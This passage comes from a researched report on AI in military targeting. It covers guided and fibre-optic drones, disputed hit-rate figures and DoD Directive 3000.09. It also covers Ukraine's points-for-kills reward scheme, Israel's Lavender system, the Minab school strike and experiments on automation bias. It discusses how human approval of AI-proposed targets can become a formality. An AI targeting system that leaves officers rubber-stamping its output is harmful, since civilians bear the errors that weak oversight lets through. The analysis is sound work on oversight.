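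Many units have instead chosen a simpler answer to jamming, fibre-optic drones. These trail a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Because the pilot has video until impact, there is less need for software to finish the attack.

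Soldiers' opinions of the recognition software also differ. One told Мартищенко, in the Radio Svoboda report *Знайшов*, that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away when the pilot can't see it. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots spotted. Both may be right, since they could have used different software on different targets. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reported in September that the technology still couldn't fully replace an operator.

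Russian troops have made their equipment harder for software to recognise by painting vehicles with zebra-like stripes and putting tyres on parked aircraft, so that they look less like the images in a model's training data. These changes should hinder software that has to recognise a target more than they hinder a basic tracker that follows whatever a pilot has picked. As with Maven's detectors, people then have to collect new images and retrain the models.

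### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The usual claim is that guidance makes a strike three or four times more likely to succeed. Most of the published numbers come from CSIS, whose interviewees included front-line operators and companies that sell the equipment.

| Drones or pilots | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap FPV missions | 10–15% succeed | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
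| Highly skilled FPV pilots | 30–50% succeed | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% succeed, against 10–20% without it | CSIS, from its research and interviews |
| Inexperienced pilots with AI-assisted targeting | Up to four times more effective | Forces News, cited by Litnarovych |

The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% is a fourfold gain, while raising it from 10% is an eightfold one. For an excellent pilot who already succeeds half the time, reaching 70% would mean only 1.4 times as many hits. The main benefit may therefore be that ordinary pilots can do what only the best could before. CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in between half an hour and a day.

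CSIS adds that a unit with guided drones often needs only one or two per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than further evidence, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%.

It is also unclear which flights the figures count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 get close enough to lock on and 30 of those hit. The guidance succeeds in 75% of the attacks in which pilots use it, but only 30% of launches end in a hit. A manufacturer would quote the higher figure. The difference could be large in practice, because the manufacturer in the Institute for the Study of War's report said that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target.

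What counts as a hit also varies. Operators told CSIS that guided drones land within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone may hit a tank but miss the part it must strike to destroy it. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, but that number is the model's confidence in a label and doesn't show how many drones reach their targets.

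None of these figures comes from a trial that compared drones with and without guidance, using similar pilots, the same targets and the same jamming. Units may save guided drones for important targets or give them to their better crews, and either would distort the comparison. A substantial improvement is still plausible, because the software removes a well-known cause of failure, the loss of the link just before impact. A hit rate measures only whether the drone reached the target its pilot picked. If the pilot has mistaken a family's van for a military one, better guidance makes the family more likely to die.

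## Who sets the aims: target lists, rules, limits and rewards

A pilot's choice of target depends on orders from higher up the chain of command. Political leaders decide what a war is for. Commanders turn that purpose into lists of targets, rules for attacking them and limits on the harm they will accept. Staff can then enter some of these orders into software.

Armed forces rarely publish the resulting settings. The table shows what they might look like in the invented case of the truck that may carry a rocket launcher.

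| Instrument | What people might order | Setting it could become |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | Stop the rocket attacks on our towns | None |
| Priority list | Attack launchers before supply vehicles | A label for each class and weights in a ranking |
| Rules of engagement | Attack only in this zone, and only if two independent sources agree | A boundary on the map and a block on any order with fewer than two reports |
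| Legal review | Consult a lawyer about any strike near a home | A compulsory step in the workflow and a filter for the no-strike list |
| Limit on civilian deaths | Ask a general if the strike may kill more than two bystanders | A cap on the damage estimate |

### From a political aim to a ranked list

None of the software in the truck example has a setting for the political aim, because none of it measures whether the towns are safer. Commanders have to guess which targets matter. If the enemy replaces its launchers faster than the strikes destroy them, the guess was wrong, but the software will keep ranking launchers first until someone changes the weights.

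According to Klare, commanders in the Iran war could use the Maven Smart System to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Someone has to decide how important each target is. Suppose a program scores each target by multiplying its importance by the chance of destroying it. A launcher with an importance of 10 and a 50% chance scores 5. A radar with an importance of 6 and a 90% chance scores 5.4, so it ranks first. If a commander raises the launcher's importance to 12, its score rises to 6 and it moves to the top, although neither target has changed. A language model can also rank targets from a plain-language instruction, and then there may be no explicit weight to inspect.

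### Rules of engagement and legal review

Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may fight, are often stricter than the law, because commanders may also want to avoid provoking a neighbouring country or losing local support. Rules about places and approvals are easy to put into software, but others depend on judging behaviour, such as whether a driver speeding towards a checkpoint is attacking or panicking. A classifier could estimate how likely the driver is to be attacking, but people would have to label its training examples and choose a threshold, with the same trade-off between false alarms and missed threats as in Lavender's case.

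Lawyers review a weapon before a military adopts it and advise commanders on particular attacks. When advising on an attack, they consider whether the target is military, whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, a test called proportionality. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so software can record a lawyer's conclusion but has no agreed formula for reaching it.

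### Limits on expected civilian deaths

Some armed forces also set a threshold for expected civilian deaths. Marc Garlasco, who worked on high-value targets at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has said that strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. Such a threshold determines how senior the approver must be. A strike below it could still be unlawful, since killing 29 civilians to destroy one truck could be excessive.

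According to Abraham's sources in +972 Magazine, the limit on civilian deaths in Gaza depended on the target's rank. They said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior operative whom Lavender had marked. For a senior commander, the army had on several occasions authorised killing more than 100 civilians.

Kingsley's investigation for The New York Times supports the figure of 20. He reported that an order on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, whereas the limit had rarely reached ten in earlier conflicts. Another early order let all strikes together endanger up to 500 civilians a day, but commanders soon dropped that limit.

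The IDF rejected Abraham's account. It told the Guardian that officers assess the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, not by category. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that they followed the law. Officers could assess every strike individually and still work under a ceiling, so the denial doesn't rule out the reported numbers. But it does conflict with a ceiling that varied with the target's rank, because that would be a judgement by category.

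A cap is easy to program, but it only works if the estimate of how many people are in the building is right. Abraham's sources said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. Suppose 24 people lived in a house and half the neighbourhood's residents have left. The software counts 12 people, so the strike falls within a cap of 15. But if all 24 stayed and took in six relatives, 30 people are inside.

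A cap on civilian deaths per strike also doesn't limit the total. A hundred strikes that each stay within a limit of 15 could kill 1,500 civilians.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on weapons that select their own targets is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) called this phrase a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks and noted that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. The directive doesn't define the phrase. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, recounts that in 2016 US diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which forces use the weapon.

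The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets, and it counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it.

A drone that chases the truck its pilot picked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself all the way. A drone set to attack any rocket launcher in the woods is autonomous, because under the directive a general class or type of target doesn't count as a specific group. By this definition, Ukraine's drones that search an area for military equipment would be autonomous whenever they attack without a person choosing the target. The Russian Molniya that exploded near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would also be autonomous, although people had chosen the place and the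 kind of target.

Tan argues that the Pentagon should explain how narrow a specific group has to be. The directive already rules out very broad descriptions such as "any armoured vehicle", but one of Tan's examples exposes a gap. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible if they attacked unlawfully.

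Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them, with a legal review each time. The officials must check, among other things, that the weapon is designed to operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and to stop or get an operator's input if it can't. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

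The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. An earlier CSIS article, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, corrected the common belief that US policy requires a human in every decision. Defense One's statement that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target is true of semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive allows an approved autonomous weapon to select its own.

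The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which appears to include the Maven Smart System and would include software like Lavender. A program could propose every target in a campaign without falling under the directive, as long as people selected from its list and fired ordinary guided missiles. The directive doesn't bind the CIA either, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out.

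The directive measures failure against what people intended. It defines an "unintended engagement" as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. A drone that hits the wrong truck has failed, but one that hits the truck its commander chose seems to have worked as intended, even if the commander was wrong to think the truck carried rockets.

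### Changes in 2026 and the UN talks

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement. It would also require that operators be able to intervene and take manual control, and that systems record the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use these records to see what labels,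 weights and caps people had set. The draft would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. It assigns testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Companies that supply AI models have also tried to set limits. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models used in Maven, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026, and its new policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association.

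Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier can change what a military can do by restricting, updating or withdrawing a model. They want the state to control the rules and the final approval, and to treat each model as a replaceable part. The June memorandum similarly orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The two sides in this dispute disagree about which people should set the limits on a model's use, but both treat it as a decision for people.

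International rules have developed slowly. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group was still working on a draft text in 2025. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control. In July 2026, Tan wrote that the core goals remained unmet, partly because countries disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

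### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine uses a points system to tell its drone units, unusually explicitly, what it wants them to hit. Units upload video of their strikes, officials check it and award points, and the units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market called Brave1.

In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, while a mobile rocket launcher could earn up to 50. It took 43 points to get a Vampire heavy bomber drone, so one destroyed tank earned almost enough for a replacement. The reward for killing a soldier rose from 2 points to 6, and by November 2025 to 12. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as much as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

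In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes in this way is called a reward function. Ukraine's scheme has the same form, but the rewards go to people.

Changing a target's point value can change which targets are most worth attacking. Killing 20 soldiers once earned as many points as destroying a tank, but at 12 points per soldier, killing four earns more. Suppose a unit needs an average of eight drones to destroy a tank and two to kill a soldier. Hunting tanks then earns 5 points per drone. Hunting soldiers earns 1 point per drone when a soldier is worth 2 points, 3 when a soldier is worth 6, and 6 when a soldier is worth 12, so only the last increase makes hunting soldiers earn more than hunting tanks.

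Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2025 that the number of soldiers killed had doubled within a month of the increase from 2 points to 6. That autumn he told the Guardian that 400 units were taking part, up from 95 in August, and that they had killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September. The points may well have shifted units' attention to infantry, but Fedorov was promoting his own scheme. His figures also don't separate its effect from other things that would raise the count, such as heavier Russian attacks, better drones or units filming more of their strikes.

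The scheme has had side effects familiar to designers of reward functions. Soldiers told the BBC in July 2025 that some units competed over targets or attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Such attacks on disabled vehicles may meet the scoring rules but do little to stop an offensive.

Officials can respond by changing the point values or rejecting such videos. Soldiers also have reasons to ignore the points, such as protecting the infantry beside them or following a commander's order. If developers trained a drone program on the points, it would not account for these reasons unless the developers added them to the reward.

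### When the number of targets replaces the aim

Even without points, commanders can start to treat the number of targets struck as the aim. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their goal. Counts are attractive because staff have them every day, while it may take months to learn whether the strikes are winning the war.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, argues that armed forces are using targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. In his view, the systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory, and leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

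By July 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted". O'Connor attributes this to sources cited by the news site Axios. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz.

Whether the campaign succeeded depends on which aims you count. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Cooper said US forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Both could be right, because a military can destroy much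 of what is on its list without getting what its political leaders want. But "degrading" an enemy is an easy aim to meet, since nearly every successful strike does it to some extent.

The exhausted target list supports part of Feldstein's argument. US forces struck targets faster than the war moved towards an end, so a shortage of targets can't have been the main obstacle in the early months. The list doesn't show that AI caused leaders to confuse striking targets with progress towards ending the war. O'Connor notes that the United States also had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan but didn't get decisive results there, long before Maven. Software may make the mistake more tempting by making the number of targets struck grow faster.

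Another danger is that, as a list empties, commanders who want to keep up the pace of strikes may add less important targets or accept weaker evidence. B. said Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold when they had too few names. Software that produces a new list after every strike makes this easier, because there will always be a target at the top of the ranking.

### How speed could make strikes more careful

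Defenders of these systems reply that faster and better-informed strikes can also be more careful. The White House memorandum states that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Fresh information can prevent some mistakes, such as the Israeli strike that killed two women after its intended target had left. Slow, manual work isn't necessarily safer. In 1988, before any of this software existed, an overwhelmed crew on the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

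Speed can also protect a military's own people, a benefit that doesn't depend on striking more targets. According to the Washington Institute, the general in charge of Air Force special operations said AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to US aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because the result depends on how commanders use the time they save. Suppose software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from 60 minutes to 10. A team can then prepare six times as many targets, or it can prepare the same number and spend another 50 minutes checking each one. A commander whose superiors ask for daily strike totals has a strong reason to prepare more targets.

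Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchecked false assumptions. He said AI that merely copies current military work can speed up such errors. He wants armed forces to assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations afterwards, because otherwise they can't tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. Developers could also build tools to prevent civilian harm, but Lewis said militaries rarely ask for them.

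## How much human approval decides

The person who approves a strike is supposed to catch false assumptions, and armed forces point to that person when critics ask whether machines now choose the targets. Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes Admiral Cooper's promise in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In another part of the same statement, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he praised AI tools for doing in seconds what once took hours or even days. That speed is in tension with his promise, because some of those hours gave people a chance to notice mistakes.

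Approval affects the outcome only if the person would refuse a bad target. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong. One officer refuses ten at random, and on average nine wrong targets get through. Another reads the evidence and refuses eight of the wrong targets and two of the right ones, so two wrong targets get through. Both officers refused ten, so the number of refusals doesn't show which one used judgement. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either, since the proposals may be good. The useful measure is how much more often an officer refuses wrong targets than right ones, and no armed force seems to have published it.

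### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known claim that human approval can be a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that scores people as suspected militants. One of Abraham's sources in +972 Magazine recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing. The source handled dozens of names a day and recalled adding nothing except a stamp of approval. B., the senior officer, said that staff checked more carefully at first. Once they believed the system was usually right, they checked only that the target was a man, which they could do by listening to a voice on the phone.

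Because the armed groups' fighters were men, checking that a target was male could catch women listed by mistake. But Lavender's other reported mistakes, such as flagging police officers, presumably involved many men. If 3,700 of Lavender's 37,000 names were wrong and 19 in 20 of those belonged to men, a perfect check of the target's sex would still leave about 3,500 wrong names.

The length of the list helps explain why the reviews are so short. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, at 20 seconds each, and more than 4,600 shifts at an hour each. Unless more analysts arrive, an officer who lowers the threshold lengthens the list and leaves less time for each name.

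The Israeli military says its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Abraham's sources described what they did in practice, which seems to have differed between units. The 20 seconds covered only the decision whether to approve the person as a target. Staff estimated the harm to civilians separately, though by the sources' account they did that badly too.

The accounts of six officers who chose to talk to a journalist can't establish how common such short checks were. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open, how many names they refused and why would largely settle the question.

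### How a school stayed on the target list

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 is better documented, although the Pentagon's inquiry remains secret. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt and the walls were painted blue and pink.

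Sources disagree about how separate the school was from the base. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* places it inside the same walled compound, while The New York Times describes it as adjacent to the base. The difference may come from which walls each outlet treats as the base's boundary. Both agree that it was a school, and some of its pupils were children of officers who worked at the base.

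People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the US record of it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site looked different and noted this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which staff develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

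The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore passed the building to Central Command labelled as a military target, and officers there used the outdated data to produce coordinates. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, in which people involved in the internal review said the Maven Smart System had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

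At least three checks could still have caught the mistake:

- **Target vetting.** This optional step tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.
- **A last look.** Reviewers normally go over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, could not establish whether anyone asked for a comparison at Minab.
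- **Civilian-harm review.** No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, draws on Bloomberg's reporting and says that Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

The no-strike list didn't help either. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had stopped updates to it.

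Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the attack. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. Missiles hit the school about an hour later, while many pupils were still waiting. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three, and Associated Press could not verify the number.

Death tolls also differ. The monitoring group Airwars established the names of 157 people killed, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. The UN mission reported the same figures. Airwars says as many as 168 people may have died, the number Iranian state media give, and Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more in March. O'Connor, writing in late November, gives 156, including 120 children. The list of names is the strongest evidence, but it may not include everyone who died.

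### People, software or both

| Account | Main cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, March 2026 | Outdated data that nobody verified | Officials thought new technology an unlikely cause |
| Albergotti, March 2026 | Analysts who missed changes in images and public information | AI would probably not have made this error |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | Outdated data, haste and staff cuts | Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much |
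| Palantir, replying to Bloomberg | None given | No evidence that its software was at fault |

Nobody in this table says that software invented the target at Minab. The mistake began with an old record, which can happen without AI. In 1999, the CIA gave the US military wrong target data based partly on outdated maps, and the resulting airstrike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade killed three people. The accounts differ over why nobody caught the mistake at Minab.

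The first two accounts appeared within three weeks of the strike. Bloomberg's came six months later, from people involved in the review, so it deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. But its sources are anonymous, and the report they describe is unpublished. Articles in several outlets, including *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), have repeated the findings, mostly without confirming them.

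Albergotti's sources rightly point out that a basic internet search could have revealed the school, but this supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Software that compares images might well have spotted the playground if somebody had run it on this site. But Maven seems to have been ranking entries from a database, and software that does this can't identify a doubtful entry unless its designers have given it some way of checking.

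Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Yet some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If both reports are right, the company and some of its users disagreed about what the software was supposed to do. An analyst who believes the software checks for old data has less reason to check for it, so the data may go unchecked.

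Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* is harsher on the users. It argues that such systems already include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so the failure lay in how the system was configured. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Palantir added such functions after the strike. The disagreement matters for blame, because users are more at fault if they ignored a warning than if they never received one.

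The number of people who approved the target may have made the decision seem safer than it was. Suppose three reviewers each miss one error in five. If they use separate evidence and their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of errors get past all three. If they all rely on the same wrong entry, they all miss the error, and so would a fourth reviewer who relied on it. Just Security makes this point about the military's lawyers, whose review would have missed the mistake if it relied on the old classification. It also suggests that Maven may have made that classification look more reliable than it was.

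Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that Minab was not an exceptional failure, because systems built to turn intelligence quickly into decisions will keep receiving intelligence that is old or incomplete. This seems right about the risk, but one strike can't show how often it leads to disaster. To know that, we would need to count how many of the roughly 13,000 targets US forces struck were outdated entries, and how many outdated entries reviewers removed in time.

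Investigators and lawyers still look for the people responsible. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, specifically directing an attack at a civilian site. Before that finding, Just Security wrote that a war-crimes case would probably fail because nobody who handled the target appeared to know it was a school. It suggested that a more realistic charge was dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law that doesn't require intent to hit a school.

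In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final call. This was his opinion, but Bloomberg also reported that people made the decision. It is quite possible that their judgement had almost no effect on it, because everything they saw pointed to a naval facility.

### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating old targets before a strike.

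Such flags could make human review much better. Suppose five of 1,000 targets have dangerously old records, and the software flags four of them along with 5% of the rest. Staff can examine the roughly 54 flagged sites far more carefully than they could examine all 1,000, even though about 50 of the flags will be false alarms. But if analysts start to treat a missing flag as proof that a site is safe to strike, they may look at the fifth target, which the software missed, less closely than they did before.

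Pentagon officials stress that Maven neither selects nor removes targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site, since recommending a target is not selecting it. But the distinction changes outcomes only if people sometimes reject recommendations. Because Maven cannot remove targets independently, a correct warning about a school has no effect until a person acts on it. Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so the same wrong entry could reach another list unless somebody fixes it at the source.

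The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. After a US strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. In the Minab case, President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think US forces were responsible, although Admiral Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

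*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that a person's approval might not guarantee control over decisions made with AI. Steven Feldstein similarly told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate.

### Experiments on automation bias

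Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Interviews about real strikes can suggest that it played a part, but they can't show what the same officer would have decided without the software. Experiments can show this because researchers control the advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with more than 500 people, first in a laboratory and then online. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw a series of images, each marked with a symbol as an enemy or a civilian and shown for less than a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants identified it as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot agree or disagree, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

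The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in more than half of cases in the first experiment and in about two-thirds in the second. Their initial judgements were right about 70% of the time, but their final ones were right only about half the time.

Deferring to a machine can be reasonable. The participants had only a fading memory of the symbol and could not look at it again. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases with two possible answers, they will disagree in about 34. The machine will be right in about 27 of those and the person in about seven, so the person will do better by always deferring than by never deferring.

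But a person who always defers to the machine has no influence on the result. All ten of the machine's errors get through, including the seven that the person had spotted. Human approval can therefore become a weaker safeguard as a system improves, because deferring to it becomes more reasonable. Officers using Lavender reportedly relaxed their checks after a sample suggested that it was right about 90% of the time. To be useful, reviewers need some evidence that the machine lacks, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to examine it.

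Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to defer to advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants got suggestions from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent each adviser was said to be. They compared participants' answers before and after the advice.

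People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's self-confidence also mattered. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could move some of them from mild distrust to too much trust. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it doesn't show what any particular course would do.

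Neither study tested a military unit. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) came closer. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked sometimes without AI, sometimes with an aggressive system, and sometimes with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the system's advice influenced their decisions, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either system.

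That last finding matters because armed forces expect the approving officer to feel responsible for the result. But cadets are still in training, and their mistakes in a simulation don't kill anyone.

### From the laboratory to a command

These experiments show that a machine's advice can change people's decisions about killing, even when the advice is worthless. They can't show how often this happens in a headquarters. Real staff have training, colleagues, lawyers and usually more than a second to look at an image. They may also know from experience where a system fails, like the soldiers who switched off Maven's detectors in bad weather. All of this should reduce automation bias.

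Wartime conditions could also make human review less reliable. Staff may be tired, have hundreds of targets to review and answer to a superior who wants them finished by the evening. Someone who rejects a valid target may have to explain the delay the same day, but someone who wrongly approves one may not learn of the mistake for months.

Real operations suggest that training doesn't remove the problem. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned in training to trust its software. But a Patriot crew has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while planners who put a fixed building on a target list usually have much longer.

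Armed forces could test how well their reviewers catch mistakes without waiting for another disaster. Airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images and record how many the security staff catch. A command could do the same during exercises by hiding known schools and clinics among the proposed targets. It could vary the time allowed for each target to see when reviewers begin to miss them. If reviewers wrote down their own judgement before seeing the software's, the command could also see how often the software changes their minds.

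### Weak review and machine goals

Evidence that people approve targets too easily bears on whether human judgement changes the outcome. It doesn't show that the machine has a goal, though people sometimes take it as evidence that the machine is really in charge. A clerk who signs every payslip without reading it will let the payroll program's mistakes through, but that doesn't mean the program is trying to overpay the staff.

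At Minab, the human review failed completely. The building was on the target list because of a wrong database entry, and the reported facts don't suggest that any software was pursuing an attack on it. If someone had corrected the entry a week earlier, the site should have dropped off the list, and there is no sign that Maven would have put it back.

Strong human review wouldn't prove that a weapon had no goal. A weapon could pursue a target even under perfect supervision, just as a dog straining towards a rabbit has a goal while its owner holds the lead.

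When human review is weak, earlier choices determine more of the outcome. For Lavender, these included the list of known militants and the threshold. For Minab, they included a database that nobody had updated, a reduced civilian-harm team and an order to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. People made these choices too, mostly long before anyone asked an officer to approve a strike.

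## Language models and agents in the targeting process

Much of the work before a strike is reading and writing. Staff search databases, compare conflicting reports and write the summary the approving officer sees. Language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written instructions, can now do part of this work. They could give software more influence over a strike without changing who formally approves it.

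### What language models do in Maven

Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several language-model tools in the Maven Smart System. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions that use a language model without writing code. Another feature uses a language model to search the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with allies, a process known to be slow.

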